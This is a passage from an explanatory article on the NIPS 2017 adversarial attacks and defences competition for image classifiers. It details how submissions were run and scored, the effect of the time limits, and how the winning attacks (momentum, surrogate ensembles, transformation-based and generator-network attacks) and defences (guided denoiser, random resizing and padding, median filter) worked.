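Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers probably scored lower on the new photographs because those photographs were a little harder. If researchers had instead overfitted to the old photographs, by choosing the designs that scored best on them year after year, the newest classifiers should have lost the most accuracy, because they had been through the most rounds of selection. They lost slightly less than older ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the old photographs corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the classifiers' ranking hardly changed.

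They supported this by building three test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the researchers recorded the share who selected it as an example of its label. One set matched the shares for ImageNet's own photographs, another required a share of at least 70%, and the last took the ten photographs with the highest shares for each label. The table also includes the results of Tramèr's network on the competition images for comparison.

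| Test images | Selection | Change in accuracy from ImageNet's validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues, matched | workers agreed about as often as on ImageNet | −11.8 points |
| Recht and colleagues, threshold | at least 70% of workers agreed | −3.2 points |
| Recht and colleagues, top images | highest agreement for each label | +2.1 points |
| NIPS 2017 competition | classifier chose the label, a person confirmed it | +18.1 points |

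The comparison is rough because Recht and colleagues averaged over many classifiers, while the competition figure is for one. Still, letting a classifier propose the labels seems to have made the images far easier to classify than asking people for the clearest examples did.

These results only partly support the organisers' third requirement. ImageNet's photographs were still good for ranking ordinary classifiers after years of reuse, so honest teams might have finished in much the same order on the old images. But the designers of those classifiers had not been trying to recognise individual photographs, and some teams in a contest might have. New images also better match the situation of a real attacker. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) therefore ran its attacks on the photographs that Recht's team had collected, which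 the classifiers' designers could not have used for training or testing.

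## How were the submitted programs run and scored?

The 5,000 final photographs could stay secret because the organisers ran all the programs themselves and the teams never had to handle the images.

### What a team uploaded

Each team submitted a folder with everything its program needed, including the weights of its neural networks. In a file called metadata.json, the team stated whether the program was an attack, a targeted attack or a defence, which script started it, and which Docker container it should run in. Docker runs a program in a sealed environment, called a container, with its own copy of the software libraries it needs. Kurakin and colleagues used it to isolate the submissions from the evaluation system and the outside world, so a program could not download missing files or send the secret photographs to its team.

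The organisers' sample programs used TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, but teams could build their own containers. A participant shared basic attacks and defences for PyTorch, a rival library, and a container to run them in, in the forum thread *PyTorch starters for NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defense*.

To start an attack on a batch with ε = 12, the evaluation system ran a command like this:

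`run_attack.sh INPUT_FOLDER OUTPUT_FOLDER 12`

The program then had to write one altered image for every photograph in the input folder, with the same size, format and file name. For a targeted attack, the input folder also contained a list that paired each file name with a target label. A defence's script took a folder of altered images and the name of an output file. The program wrote each image's file name and the label it had chosen to that file.

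The organisers gave teams a script so they could rehearse the evaluation themselves. It ran a set of attacks against a set of defences on the DEV images, calculated the scores, and produced tables showing how many images each defence had labelled correctly against each attack. The script used a single ε for the whole run, whereas in the competition ε varied between batches.

### From photographs to labels

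Kurakin and colleagues describe the evaluation as an algorithm. For the final round it amounts to these steps:

1. Split the 5,000 photographs into 50 batches of 100, and draw a value of ε at random for each batch.
2. Run every attack on every batch.
3. Clip every altered image to the batch's perturbation limit.
4. Run every defence on every batch of altered images from every attack, and record the labels.
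5. Find out which attacks and defences processed all their images, and compute the scores.

The organisers drew ε once per batch, so all attacks worked under the same limit on the same photographs. The draw could still make the whole contest slightly easier or harder. If four values are equally likely, each comes up in 12.5 of 50 batches on average, but 9 or 16 would not be unusual.

Exceeding the limit gave an attack no advantage, because the evaluation system clipped any larger change in step 3, before a defence received the image. The organisers therefore didn't have to disqualify anyone for exceeding it, and a team with a small bug in its code did not lose its whole entry. Exceeding the limit could still make an attack less effective, because the clipped changes differed from the ones it had calculated.

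### Which values ε could take

In the organisers' algorithm, ε is 4, 8, 12 or 16. But Akiba's team, which competed as iwiwi, writes in the same report that ε could be any whole number from 4 to 16. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* gives only the range.

Sharma and colleagues, who restate the 2017 rules, describe ε as an integer from 4 to 16 inclusive that the organisers chose at test time. Probably both accounts are right, and the rules allowed any integer in that range but the organisers used only four. The algorithm describes what the organisers actually ran, so it is the better guide to the final round.

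Teams had to prepare for every possible ε. The network that Akiba's team trained produced 13 perturbations for each photograph, one for each value, and the program used the one that matched the batch. If the organisers drew only four values, nine of the 13 were never used. The Tsinghua team's targeted attack used one set of surrogates when ε was below 8 and another when it was 8 or more. With only four values, the first set would have run only when ε was 4, on about a quarter of the batches.

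The discrepancy has little effect on overall difficulty, because the average ε is 10 either way. However, about half of the batches get the smallest or largest limit under the four-value draw, compared with about 15% under the 13-value draw.

Some defences were much more sensitive to ε than others. Berdibekov tested an ensemble of four adversarially trained networks on adversarial images crafted against a set of networks that included those four. With his median filter in front, the ensemble mislabelled about 40% of the images at ε = 16 and 10.6% at ε = 2, a value below the competition's range. Without the filter, it still mislabelled 91.9% at ε = 2. A score that averages over all values of ε does not show such differences.

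### The scoring formulas

A non-targeted attack earned a point for each wrong label, a targeted attack earned one for each target label, and a defence earned one for each correct label, whichever kind of attack had altered the image. The organisers divided each total by the highest possible total, so every score lay between 0 and 1.

To write this in symbols, let $I_k$ be photograph number *k*, $y_k$ its true label, $t_k$ its target label and *N* the number of photographs. An attack *a* turns a photograph into an altered image, and a defence *d* turns an image into a label. *A* is the set of attacks that count towards the defences' scores, including both kinds, and *D* is the set of defences that count towards the attacks' scores. Square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The average scores are:

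$$S_{\text{non-targeted}}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N} \sum_{d \in D} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[\, d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k \,\big]$$

$$S_{\text{targeted}}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N} \sum_{d \in D} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[\, d(a(I_k, t_k)) = t_k \,\big]$$

$$S_{\text{defence}}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[\, d(a(I_k)) = y_k \,\big]$$

In the last formula, a targeted attack also receives $t_k$, which the organisers leave out to keep the notation short.

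These scores decided the ranking. After the competition, Kurakin and colleagues also computed a worst-case score for each defence and each non-targeted attack. For a defence, it is the share of images labelled correctly against the attack that did it the most damage. For an attack, it is the share of images that fooled the defence that resisted it best:

$$W(d) = \frac{1}{N} \min_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[\, d(a(I_k)) = y_k \,\big] \qquad W(a) = \frac{1}{N} \min_{d \in D} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[\, d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k \,\big]$$

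The organisers did not publish worst-case scores for targeted attacks because these were all zero. For every targeted attack, at least one defence never output the target label.

The two kinds of score can rank the same programs differently. For example, in a made-up contest with ten photographs, two non-targeted attacks (P and Q) and a targeted attack (R) face two defences (X and Y). The table shows how many images each defence labels correctly.

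| Attack | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| P (non-targeted) | 9 | 2 |
| Q (non-targeted) | 6 | 7 |
| R (targeted) | 9 | 9 |

Attack P fools defence X once and defence Y eight times, which makes 9 successes out of 20 and an average score of 0.45. Attack Q has 7 successes and an average score of 0.35, so P ranks higher. But P's worst-case score, against X, is 0.1, while Q's is 0.3. X labels 24 of 30 images correctly and scores 0.8 on average and 0.6 in the worst case. Y scores 0.6 on average and 0.2 in the worst case.

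Attack R causes two wrong labels. If one of them is the target label, R scores 1 out of 20, or 0.05. Neither R nor the defence gets a point for the other wrong label. In the non-targeted track, either the attack or the defence always gets the point for an image.

### Crashes and timeouts

If a program had not finished a batch after 500 seconds, the evaluation system interrupted it and started it on the next batch. Attacks scored no points for images they failed to produce, and defences scored none for images they failed to label.

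Refusing to classify an image earned a defence the same score as a wrong answer, so even a random guess was better. This rule made the defences easy to compare. But detectors like the ten that Carlini and Wagner broke let a system refuse to classify suspicious images, and teams had no reason to enter one on its own.

In the scoring formulas, a missing label counts as a wrong one. An attacker could therefore have earned points with image files that made a defence crash or run out of time, without fooling any classifier. To prevent this, the organisers used a defence to score attacks only if it had labelled every image from every attack.

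The organisers similarly counted an attack towards the defences' scores only if it had produced every image. When an attack produced no image, the formulas treated the defence's answer as correct and gave the attack no point. Without the organisers' rule, every defence would have gained a point for each missing image, even if it was easy to fool. The order of the defences would have stayed the same, since they all faced the same missing images, but their scores would have been too high.

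Both exclusions were all-or-nothing. An attack that missed the time limit on one of the 50 batches stayed in the ranking and lost at most 2% of its own possible points, but it no longer affected the defences' scores at all, even if it was one of the strongest attacks in the contest. Likewise, a very good defence that crashed once would have stopped lowering the attacks' scores.

### How many opponents counted

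The organisers do not state how many attacks and defences they excluded for this reason, but the numbers follow from their results. For each of the best entries they published both the score and the raw number of points. Dividing the points by the score gives the highest possible total, and dividing that by 5,000 images gives the number of opponents. For the winning defence and the winning non-targeted attack, the calculation is:

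$$\frac{691{,}044}{0.953164} \approx 725{,}000 = 145 \times 5{,}000 \qquad\quad \frac{410{,}363}{0.781644} \approx 525{,}000 = 105 \times 5{,}000$$

So 145 attacks counted towards the defences' scores, and 105 defences towards the attacks' scores. The other published results give the same totals, and the scores have six decimal places, so any error is less than one point. Kurakin and colleagues write that they used the same divisor for all submissions, but that can only be true within the defence track and within the attack tracks.

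Teams had submitted 156 attacks and 107 defences, so at least 11 attacks and 2 defences seem to have dropped out. Xie's team reports that the organisers evaluated its defence against 156 attacks. That must be the number submitted, because dividing 725,000 points by 156 attacks would give a fractional number of images, about 4,647.4.

It is unclear whether any of these numbers include the organisers' own sample programs, which did take part. Tramèr and colleagues, whose network came 56th, write that the organisers included it as a baseline defence. If the 145 attacks include some samples but the 156 do not, more than 11 of the teams' own attacks dropped out.

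Attacks failed more often than defences (about 7% compared with 2%), even though each defence had to process 156 times as many images. The time limit is a likely reason, because many attacks ran close to it.

### What the evaluation cost

Kurakin and colleagues give the median time per batch for each of the best programs, which was 51 seconds for the winning defence. That defence had to process 7,250 batches, 50 from each of 145 attacks, which would have taken about 103 machine-hours if the median was typical. The true figure was probably nearer 110 hours, because the defences also ran against attacks that the organisers later excluded.

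Each of the 100 cloud machines ran one program on one batch at a time. Together they could have tested the winning defence in about an hour, but testing all 107 defences against 156 attacks on 50 batches required 834,600 separate runs. If every defence had been as fast as the best sample defence, which took 17 seconds per batch, the machines would have needed about a day and a half. They would have needed five days at the winner's speed, and twelve and a half days at the speed of the slowest defence in the top five, which took 129 seconds per batch.

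The attacks needed much less computing time, because each one ran only once on each batch. They took at most 45 machine-days, less than a tenth of the roughly 490 that the defences would have needed at the winner's speed.

The time limit also helped the organisers keep to their timetable. If every defence had used its full 500 seconds, the evaluation would have taken 48 days on 100 machines. According to toshi-k, the results leaderboard went up on 14 November, 44 days after the deadline. For the same number of entries, the practice rounds needed a fifth of the computation because they used 1,000 images instead of 5,000.

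### How the time limit shaped the entries

The 500-second limit allowed five seconds per image. According to Sharma and colleagues, it included the time a program needed to start up and load its networks. They also report that the machine had 24 gigabytes of memory and a Tesla K80 graphics processor.

The organisers' sample fast gradient sign attack, which uses a single step, took 17 seconds per batch. Their iterative targeted attack took 127 seconds for 20 steps. If both used a network of the same size, each extra step took about six seconds, and a team could run roughly 80 steps on one network within the 500-second limit.

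A team could divide these steps between surrogate networks in different ways. The Tsinghua team's non-targeted attack used eight networks, so it had to compute eight gradients at every step and could take only about ten steps. Its targeted attack used two networks for 40 steps when ε was below 8, and five networks for 20 steps otherwise.

| Attack | Track | Networks and steps | Median seconds per batch |
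|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' fast gradient sign sample | non-targeted | 1 network, 1 step | 17 |
| Akiba's team | non-targeted | network trained in advance | 76 |
| Organisers' iterative sample | targeted | 1 network, 20 steps | 127 |
| Tsinghua team | targeted | 2 networks, 40 steps, or 5 networks, 20 steps | 392 |
| Huang | non-targeted | 7 networks, fewer in later steps | 421 |
| Tsinghua team | non-targeted | 8 networks, 10 steps | 423 |
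| toshi-k | non-targeted | 3 networks, 15 steps | 448 |
| FatFingers | targeted | varied by network | 493 |

toshi-k chose 15 steps for the non-targeted attack and 14 for the targeted one so that they would finish in time, and expected that more steps or more networks would make both stronger. The non-targeted attack computed 45 gradients per image and took slightly longer than the Tsinghua team's attack, which computed 80. The networks differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but efficient code probably gave some teams an advantage.

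Other teams saved time by dropping networks they had already fooled. Huang noticed that his attack usually fooled ordinary networks within three or four steps, while adversarially trained ones took longer. So he left the ordinary networks out of the later steps, and found a good schedule by trial and error on the DEV set. He also stored his networks in a form that loaded quickly. FatFingers' program chose which networks to skip automatically during the attack. At each step, it checked how well the attack was working on each network and skipped those where it had already done well enough.

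Several teams used almost all the time allowed. The non-targeted attack by the team Stanford & Sun took a median of 497 seconds per batch, and four of the top five targeted attacks took between 414 and 495 seconds. A program can safely run this close to the limit if it checks the clock and stops in time. Without such a check, a team could have lost a whole batch if the machine ran slightly slower.

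The attack by Akiba's team was 5.5 to 6.5 times faster than the other four attacks in the non-targeted top five. The team had done most of the computing beforehand, when it trained its network on 128 graphics processors. Akiba attributes the speed to the attack only having to run the network forwards, without computing gradients. That seems slightly too simple, because the team's section of the organisers' report describes giving the network gradients from one public classifier as an extra input. The program would have needed to compute these gradients once for each image.

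The rules did not limit computing before the deadline, so a team with a lot of hardware could get around the time limit by doing work in advance. This advantage grew when the time limit was shorter. The 2018 successor contest allowed one second per image, on a faster graphics processor, so Sharma and colleagues had to cut the Tsinghua attack from ten steps to seven. The shortened attack came only seventh in a practice round. For their winning entry, they switched to a network trained in advance, like the one Akiba's team had used.

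The time limit constrained the defences much less, because classifying an image requires no gradients. The top five took between 51 and 129 seconds per batch. Xie's team used some of the spare time to classify each image 30 times, with different random resizing and padding, and average the results. This took 126 seconds. The sample defence took 17 seconds to classify each image once with the same network. Since 30 classifications took only about seven times as long as one, the sample defence probably spent most of its time starting up. The winning defence, which ran four networks with a denoiser in front of each, was the fastest of the five and used about a tenth of the time allowed.

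## Which attacks and defences won, and how did they work?

The Tsinghua team, competing as TSAIL, won all three tracks. It beat Huang in the non-targeted track by only 2,514 successes out of a possible 525,000. Its lead was clearer in the defence track, where it made 39% fewer errors than Xie's second-placed team. The table gives average scores, with the organisers' best sample program in each track as a baseline.

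| Rank | Defence | Non-targeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL, 95.3% | TSAIL, 78.2% | TSAIL, 40.2% |
| 2 | iyswim (Xie's team), 92.4% | Sangxia (Huang), 77.7% | Sangxia (Huang), 36.9% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas, 91.5% | Stanford & Sun, 77.4% | FatFingers, 36.8% |
| 4 | erko (Berdibekov), 91.2% | iwiwi (Akiba's team), 76.9% | Anil Thomas, 36.5% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns, 91.1% | toshi-k, 75.6% | WNP, 34.8% |
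| Best baseline | Tramèr's network alone, 77.3% (56th) | fast gradient sign method, 34.6% (44th) | iterative method, 20 steps, 20.0% (24th) |

### The momentum attack

The standard one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, often fails to fool even the network that supplied the gradient. The standard iterative attack, with ten small steps, almost always fools that network, but its images fool other networks less often than the one-step images do. The Tsinghua team measured this for *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* by attacking Inception v3 with ε = 16. The table shows how often three networks mislabelled the resulting images.

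| Attack on Inception v3 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Tramèr's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 1 step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 4.8% |
| Basic iterative method, 10 steps | 100.0% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Team's momentum attack, 10 steps | 100.0% | 48.8% | 7.8% |

The team compares making an adversarial image to training a network, with the surrogate as the training data and an unknown network as new data. A single step underfits the surrogate, while ten steps that each follow the latest gradient overfit it, because they can end in a small region around the photograph where only the surrogate makes a mistake.

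Momentum is a technique from 1964 that people often use when training networks. It keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the total instead of the latest gradient. The team applied it to the image. At each step, the attack does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at the current image.
2. It divides the gradient by the sum of the absolute values of all its entries, because the size of the raw gradient varies from step to step.
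3. It multiplies the running total *g* by a decay factor μ and adds the scaled gradient.
4. It moves every colour value by α in the direction given by the sign of the total.

In symbols, with $\|\cdot\|_1$ for the sum of absolute values:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The total, *g*, starts at zero. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so no colour value can move by more than ε. If μ is 0, earlier gradients have no effect and the attack is the basic iterative method. If μ is 1, *g* is the sum of all scaled gradients so far. The team tried values of μ from 0 to 2, found that attacks on unknown networks worked best at around 1, and used 1 in the competition.

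Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, ε is 8 and the attack takes four steps, so α is 2. Its scaled gradients for red over the four steps are +5, +3, −2 and +4 millionths. These sizes are realistic because the absolute values of the scaled gradients for a competition image's 268,203 colour values add up to 1. For simplicity, the table uses the same gradients for both attacks.

| Step | Scaled gradient | Red value, basic iterative method | Running total | Red value, momentum |
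|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 122 | 5 | 122 |
| 2 | +3 | 124 | 8 | 124 |
| 3 | −2 | 122 | 6 | 126 |
| 4 | +4 | 124 | 10 | 128 |

At the third step the gradient becomes negative, so the basic method lowers red to 124. With momentum, the total is still positive, so red keeps rising and reaches the limit of 128. A stronger negative gradient would have reversed the direction. For example, a gradient of −9 would have brought the total down to −1, and red would have dropped to 122.

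The team supports its explanation with two measurements. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, the basic method became gradually worse at fooling unknown networks, while the momentum attack stayed good at it. Successive changes to the image also pointed in more similar directions with momentum. But the team mentions another possible reason, which the example illustrates. Pixel values that don't reverse direction end up further from where they started, so the whole perturbation is larger, although no single value changes by more than ε. The measurements do not distinguish between the two explanations.

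### Attacking eight networks at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues had already used groups of surrogate networks to make attacks transfer better, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). An image that fools several networks is more likely to exploit a weakness they all share, and so to fool another network. The Tsinghua team likened using more surrogates to training on more data.

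An attack can combine networks at different points in the calculation. A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities, from which the attack computes the loss. The Tsinghua team averaged the logits:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the list of logits from network *k*, and $w_k$ is that network's weight. The attack computes a single gradient through *f*, as if it were one large network.

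To compare the options, the team attacked three ordinary networks together and tested the resulting images on Inception v3, which it had held out. The images fooled Inception v3 87.9% of the time when the team averaged logits, 83.3% when it averaged probabilities and 81.9% when it averaged losses. Averaging logits also worked best when the team held out each of the other networks instead.

FatFingers, working on targeted attacks, compared only the last two options and found that averaging losses was better. The team's reason is that the average of probabilities sits inside a logarithm, which ties the networks together and makes the loss hard to optimise. An invented case makes this concrete. One network gives the target label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.0001. The average is about 0.45, which looks like good progress, although the second network is not fooled at all. The gradient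 is little help in fooling it either. With *M* networks and $p_i$ for the target's probability in network *i*,

$$\nabla_x \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} p_i\Big) = \sum_{i} \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla_x \log p_i$$

Each network's weight is proportional to the probability it gives the target, so the second network has a weight of about 0.0001. If the attack averages the losses instead, each network has a weight of one half.

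For the competition, the Tsinghua team combined eight networks, four ordinary and four adversarially trained. Seven had equal weights of 1/7.25, or about 14%, and the eighth, an adversarially trained Inception v3, had a quarter of that.

The two accounts of the attack differ on one of the ordinary networks, a ResNet. Kurakin and colleagues list the 101-layer version, whereas *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* lists the 152-layer version. The team's notes on its code, *Non Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, give only the number of networks, eight. The team used the 152-layer version in its other experiments, so it may have listed that version by mistake when describing its entry. The difference probably had little effect on the score, since this was only one of the eight networks.

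Momentum and multiple surrogates worked well together. In one test, the team held out Tramèr's ensemble adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 and attacked six other networks for 20 steps. The resulting images fooled the held-out network 23.3% of the time with momentum and 9.9% without. In the competition, the team included this network among its eight surrogates.

### The targeted version

For the targeted track, the Tsinghua team changed both the scaling and the size of the steps. Writing *t* for the step and $y_{target}$ for the target label, the attack computes

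$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{target})}{\mathrm{std}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{target})\big)}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{Clip}_{[-2,2]}\big(\mathrm{round}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

The attack divides the gradient by its standard deviation, so a typical entry has a size of about 1, and rounds the running total to a whole number between −2 and 2. Totals of 0.3, −0.8 and 2.7 become 0, −1 and 2, so the attack leaves the first colour value alone, raises the second by α and lowers the third by 2α. The sign function would have moved all three by α. The team says the extra values give the attack a larger space to search.

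The surrogates also had unequal weights. When ε was 8 or more, the ordinary Inception v3 and Tramèr's network each had a weight of 4/11, and three other adversarially trained networks had 1/11 each. When ε was below 8, Inception v3 had a weight of 1/3 and Tramèr's network had 2/3.

dongyp13, in *Targeted Adversarial Attack*, the notes that accompany the code, suggests a reason why targeted attacks did not transfer: with 1,000 labels, the boundary between any two of them may look quite different from one network to the next. But the team's own tests with larger changes produced some transfer. These tests limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of each colour value, and allowed a typical change of 48, three times the competition's maximum. Using six surrogates, the momentum attack made held-out ordinary networks give the target label 17% to 22% of the time. Held-out adversarially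 trained networks did so at most 2% of the time.

### Random transformations of the image

Huang came within half a percentage point of the winning non-targeted attack without using momentum. His attack avoids overfitting by distorting the image slightly at random before computing each gradient. The distortion is a projective transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch or tilt a picture as if the camera had moved. It has eight parameters, written θ. If $T_\theta$ is the transformation, $f_1$ to $f_k$ are the surrogates and $\hat{y}$ is the label that an ordinary classifier gives the photograph, the attack looks for the altered image $x'$ that makes the average loss as high as possible:

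$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{\theta_i}\Big[ J\big(f_i(T_{\theta_i}(x')), \hat{y}\big) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible transformations. This average is hard to compute exactly, so at each step the program samples a few transformations and averages their gradients. It also adds a little random noise to the image first, as Tramèr's group had done. It then moves each colour value up or down, according to the sign of the averaged gradient, by a step size Huang had fixed in advance.

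A perturbation that fools a network only when every pixel is exactly in place will fail under most of the transformations and barely raise the average loss, so the attack favours perturbations that survive small movements. This should also help against defences that resize or shift the image, as Xie's did. Huang writes that, as far as he knows, nobody had explicitly described attacking image classifiers with random projective transformations before.

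### A network that produces the altered image

Akiba's team trained a neural network to generate the attack. The network receives an image and produces a perturbation, which the program adds to the image. iwiwi, in *nips17 adversarial attack*, credits the basic framework to adversarial transformation networks, a method that Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer had published earlier in 2017. Akiba's team used a much larger network and set a fixed limit on the change to the image, whereas Baluja and Fischer's training tried to keep the change small.

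Akiba describes the training as a loop:

1. The attack network turns a photograph into an altered image.
2. A public classifier labels that image.
3. The training program computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image.
4. It carries the gradient back into the attack network and changes that network's weights, so that the next images will raise the loss further.

An ordinary attack stops after the third step and uses the gradient to change one image. Here the gradient improves a network that can then alter any photograph. Written with *a* for the attack network and $\theta_a$ for its weights, the team maximised the loss over all training photographs:

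$$\max_{\theta_a} \; \sum_{x} J\Big(f\big(\mathrm{Clip}(x + a(x; \theta_a))\big),\, y\Big)$$

The team made three additions. It summed the losses of eight classifiers, half of them adversarially trained, so that the images would transfer to other classifiers. It gave the network a separate output for each permitted ε, so that the perturbation would suit the limit. It also gave the network an extra input, the gradients from Tramèr's network, which the team considered the strongest public defence.

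The altered images look different from those of other attacks. The network learned, without being explicitly programmed to, to flatten fine textures such as a panda's fur and add patterns that resemble the edges of jigsaw pieces.

The attack came fourth by average score but first in the PageRank-style ranking. Akiba takes this as a sign that it was especially effective against the best defences, whose designers had prepared for gradient attacks but not for this kind of attack. This is plausible, since the Tsinghua team trained its denoiser on fast gradient sign and iterative attacks, and writes that adding examples from adversarial transformation networks would probably improve the denoiser.

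### The guided denoiser

The winning defence is designed to remove the perturbation before classifying the image. The obvious way to train a denoiser is to have it reconstruct original photographs from altered copies. The loss is then the total absolute difference between the colour values of the original $x$ and the denoiser's output $\hat{x}$, written $\|\hat{x} - x\|_1$.

The Tsinghua team first tried this in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, but it worked badly. At ε = 16, the denoiser removed more than half of the noise from images made to fool Inception v3. But Inception v3 labelled only 13.8% of the denoised images correctly, compared with 14.4% when it had no defence. The team then compared the network's internal values for original and denoised images. The remaining noise was small in the early layers but grew from layer to layer,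 and near the output it was almost as large as the disturbance the attack caused without denoising.

The team therefore trained the denoiser on what happens inside the classifier. During training, a classifier with fixed weights processes both the original photograph and the denoised image. The loss is the difference between the values that they produce at a chosen layer *l*:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

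The denoiser can leave noise in the image as long as the classifier responds to the result as it would to the original. For its entry, the team compared the values for the two images at the last convolutional layer, which contains the features used to determine the label. This training doesn't require the photographs' true labels.

The denoiser is a U-net, a network that shrinks the image in several stages and then enlarges it again. Direct connections between stages of the same size preserve fine detail. The U-net estimates only the noise, which the program then subtracts from the image. When the team removed these connections and trained the network to rebuild the whole picture instead, Inception v3's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 76.7% to 58.3%.

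The next table shows the accuracy of Inception v3 on ordinary ImageNet photographs with different defences, at ε = 16. In the middle column, the attacker had the weights of Inception v3 but did not know about the denoiser.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Attacks using Inception v3 | Attacks using Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
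| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Denoiser trained on features | 76.1% | 67.4% | 71.8% |

The word "denoiser" is slightly misleading. A closely related version, trained on the logits, left more noise in the pixels than the attack had added. Its output partly matched the attacker's noise, so it removed some of that noise, but it also added changes that made the image easier to classify. The team calls this version an "anti-adversarial transformer".

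This version of the denoiser also worked on image classes and models it had not been trained on. The team trained one on 750 of ImageNet's classes and tested it on photographs from the other 250. It raised Inception v3's accuracy on those photographs from 41.7% to 72.2% under attacks generated with Inception v4. A denoiser trained for Inception v3 also protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained for that ResNet.

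For these experiments, the team made seven altered versions of each of 30,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε from 1 to 16, for a total of 210,000 training images. For the competition entry, it applied its 14 attacks to 20,000 photographs. By comparison, Tramèr's group had used ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs for adversarial training.

The entry used four classifiers. Tramèr's group had adversarially trained two of them, and the other two were ordinary ones, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101. The program averaged all four classifiers' logits and chose the label with the highest average.

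### Random resizing and padding

The defence from Xie's team needed no training. It resizes each image to a random size between 310 and 330 pixels square, places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame and fills the rest with black. It also mirrors the image half the time. Then it passes the result to Tramèr's network.

An image of *n* by *n* pixels fits into the frame in (332 − *n*)² positions. If the size is 320, for example, there are 11 spare pixels in each direction, so the image can start at 12 horizontal and 12 vertical positions, which makes 144 placements. Adding up all the sizes gives

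$$\sum_{n=310}^{330} (332 - n)^2 = 22^2 + 21^2 + \dots + 2^2 = 3{,}794$$

patterns, or 7,588 with mirroring, from which the program drew 30 for each image. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, used sizes from 299 upwards in their experiments, which gives 12,528 patterns. They narrowed the range for the competition to improve accuracy.

The idea is that an iterative attack fits its perturbation so closely to one network that even a tiny shift of the image can make it fail. To test this, the team attacked Inception v3 using images with a single row and column of padding, placed in three of the four possible arrangements, then tested the same images in the fourth. DeepFool, an iterative attack, reduced the network's accuracy to 0.9% in the three arrangements used for the attack, but accuracy was 97.2% in the fourth. With a stronger iterative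 attack by Carlini and Wagner, accuracy was 0.8% in the first three and 70.2% in the fourth.

These tests probably exaggerate the effect on the competition's attacks. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels, so the altered image barely crosses it and a slight disturbance can bring it back. The competition did not reward attacks for making smaller changes, and they could use the full ε.

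Moving the image weakened single-step attacks much less. In the same padding test with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 10, accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 38.8%. Xie and his co-authors therefore combined random resizing and padding with Tramèr's adversarially trained network, which already resisted single-step attacks. Under the same attack, with the full range of resizing and padding patterns, an ordinary Inception v3 labelled 52.4% of the images correctly, while Tramèr's network labelled 94.3% correctly.

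Tramèr's network scored 77.3% alone, and Xie's entry scored 92.4% with the same weights, so the additions prevented about two thirds of the errors. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the random patterns from that of averaging 30 answers. Elsewhere, Xie and colleagues found that random changes to brightness, saturation, hue or contrast were much less effective than resizing and padding, so moving the pixels does seem to matter.

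Random resizing and padding had little effect on accuracy for unaltered images. Tramèr's network still correctly labelled 99.2% of the images it had labelled correctly before these changes.

### The median filter

Berdibekov's defence is the simplest one described in the organisers' report. It applies his two-by-two median filter to the image, then averages the predictions of four public adversarially trained networks. If the four red values in a window are all 120 and an attack raises one of them to 136, the median is still 120. If the attack raises all four together, the median rises too, so perturbations that change neighbouring pixels in similar ways could get past this defence.

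Kurakin and colleagues include results from Berdibekov that suggest the filter does not work by cleaning the image. On the ordinary network Inception v4, the filter made little difference to any attack. The table shows how often his four adversarially trained networks together gave a wrong label at ε = 16.

| Surrogates used by the attack | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary networks | 28.8% | 35.0% |
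| The four adversarially trained networks | 100.0% | 39.4% |
| Five ordinary networks and the same four | 99.4% | 43.1% |

The filter helped a great deal when the attacker had computed the perturbation on the same four networks, but did slightly more harm than good when the attacker had used only ordinary networks. It seems to break the close fit between a perturbation and the adversarially trained networks it was made for. If it worked by removing noise, it should have helped in all three cases, and Berdibekov himself suspected that it does not clean the images.

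He reports that the ensemble of all four networks worked best, but in his tables Tramèr's network alone behind the same filter made slightly fewer errors against each of these attacks. This difference may not mean much because there were so few test images. The ensemble scored 91.2% in the competition, about 14 points more than Tramèr's network scored without any additions.

### What the leading entries had in common

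All of these entries used public networks, and every one used Tramèr's.

| Entry | Adversarially trained networks | Ordinary networks | What the team added |
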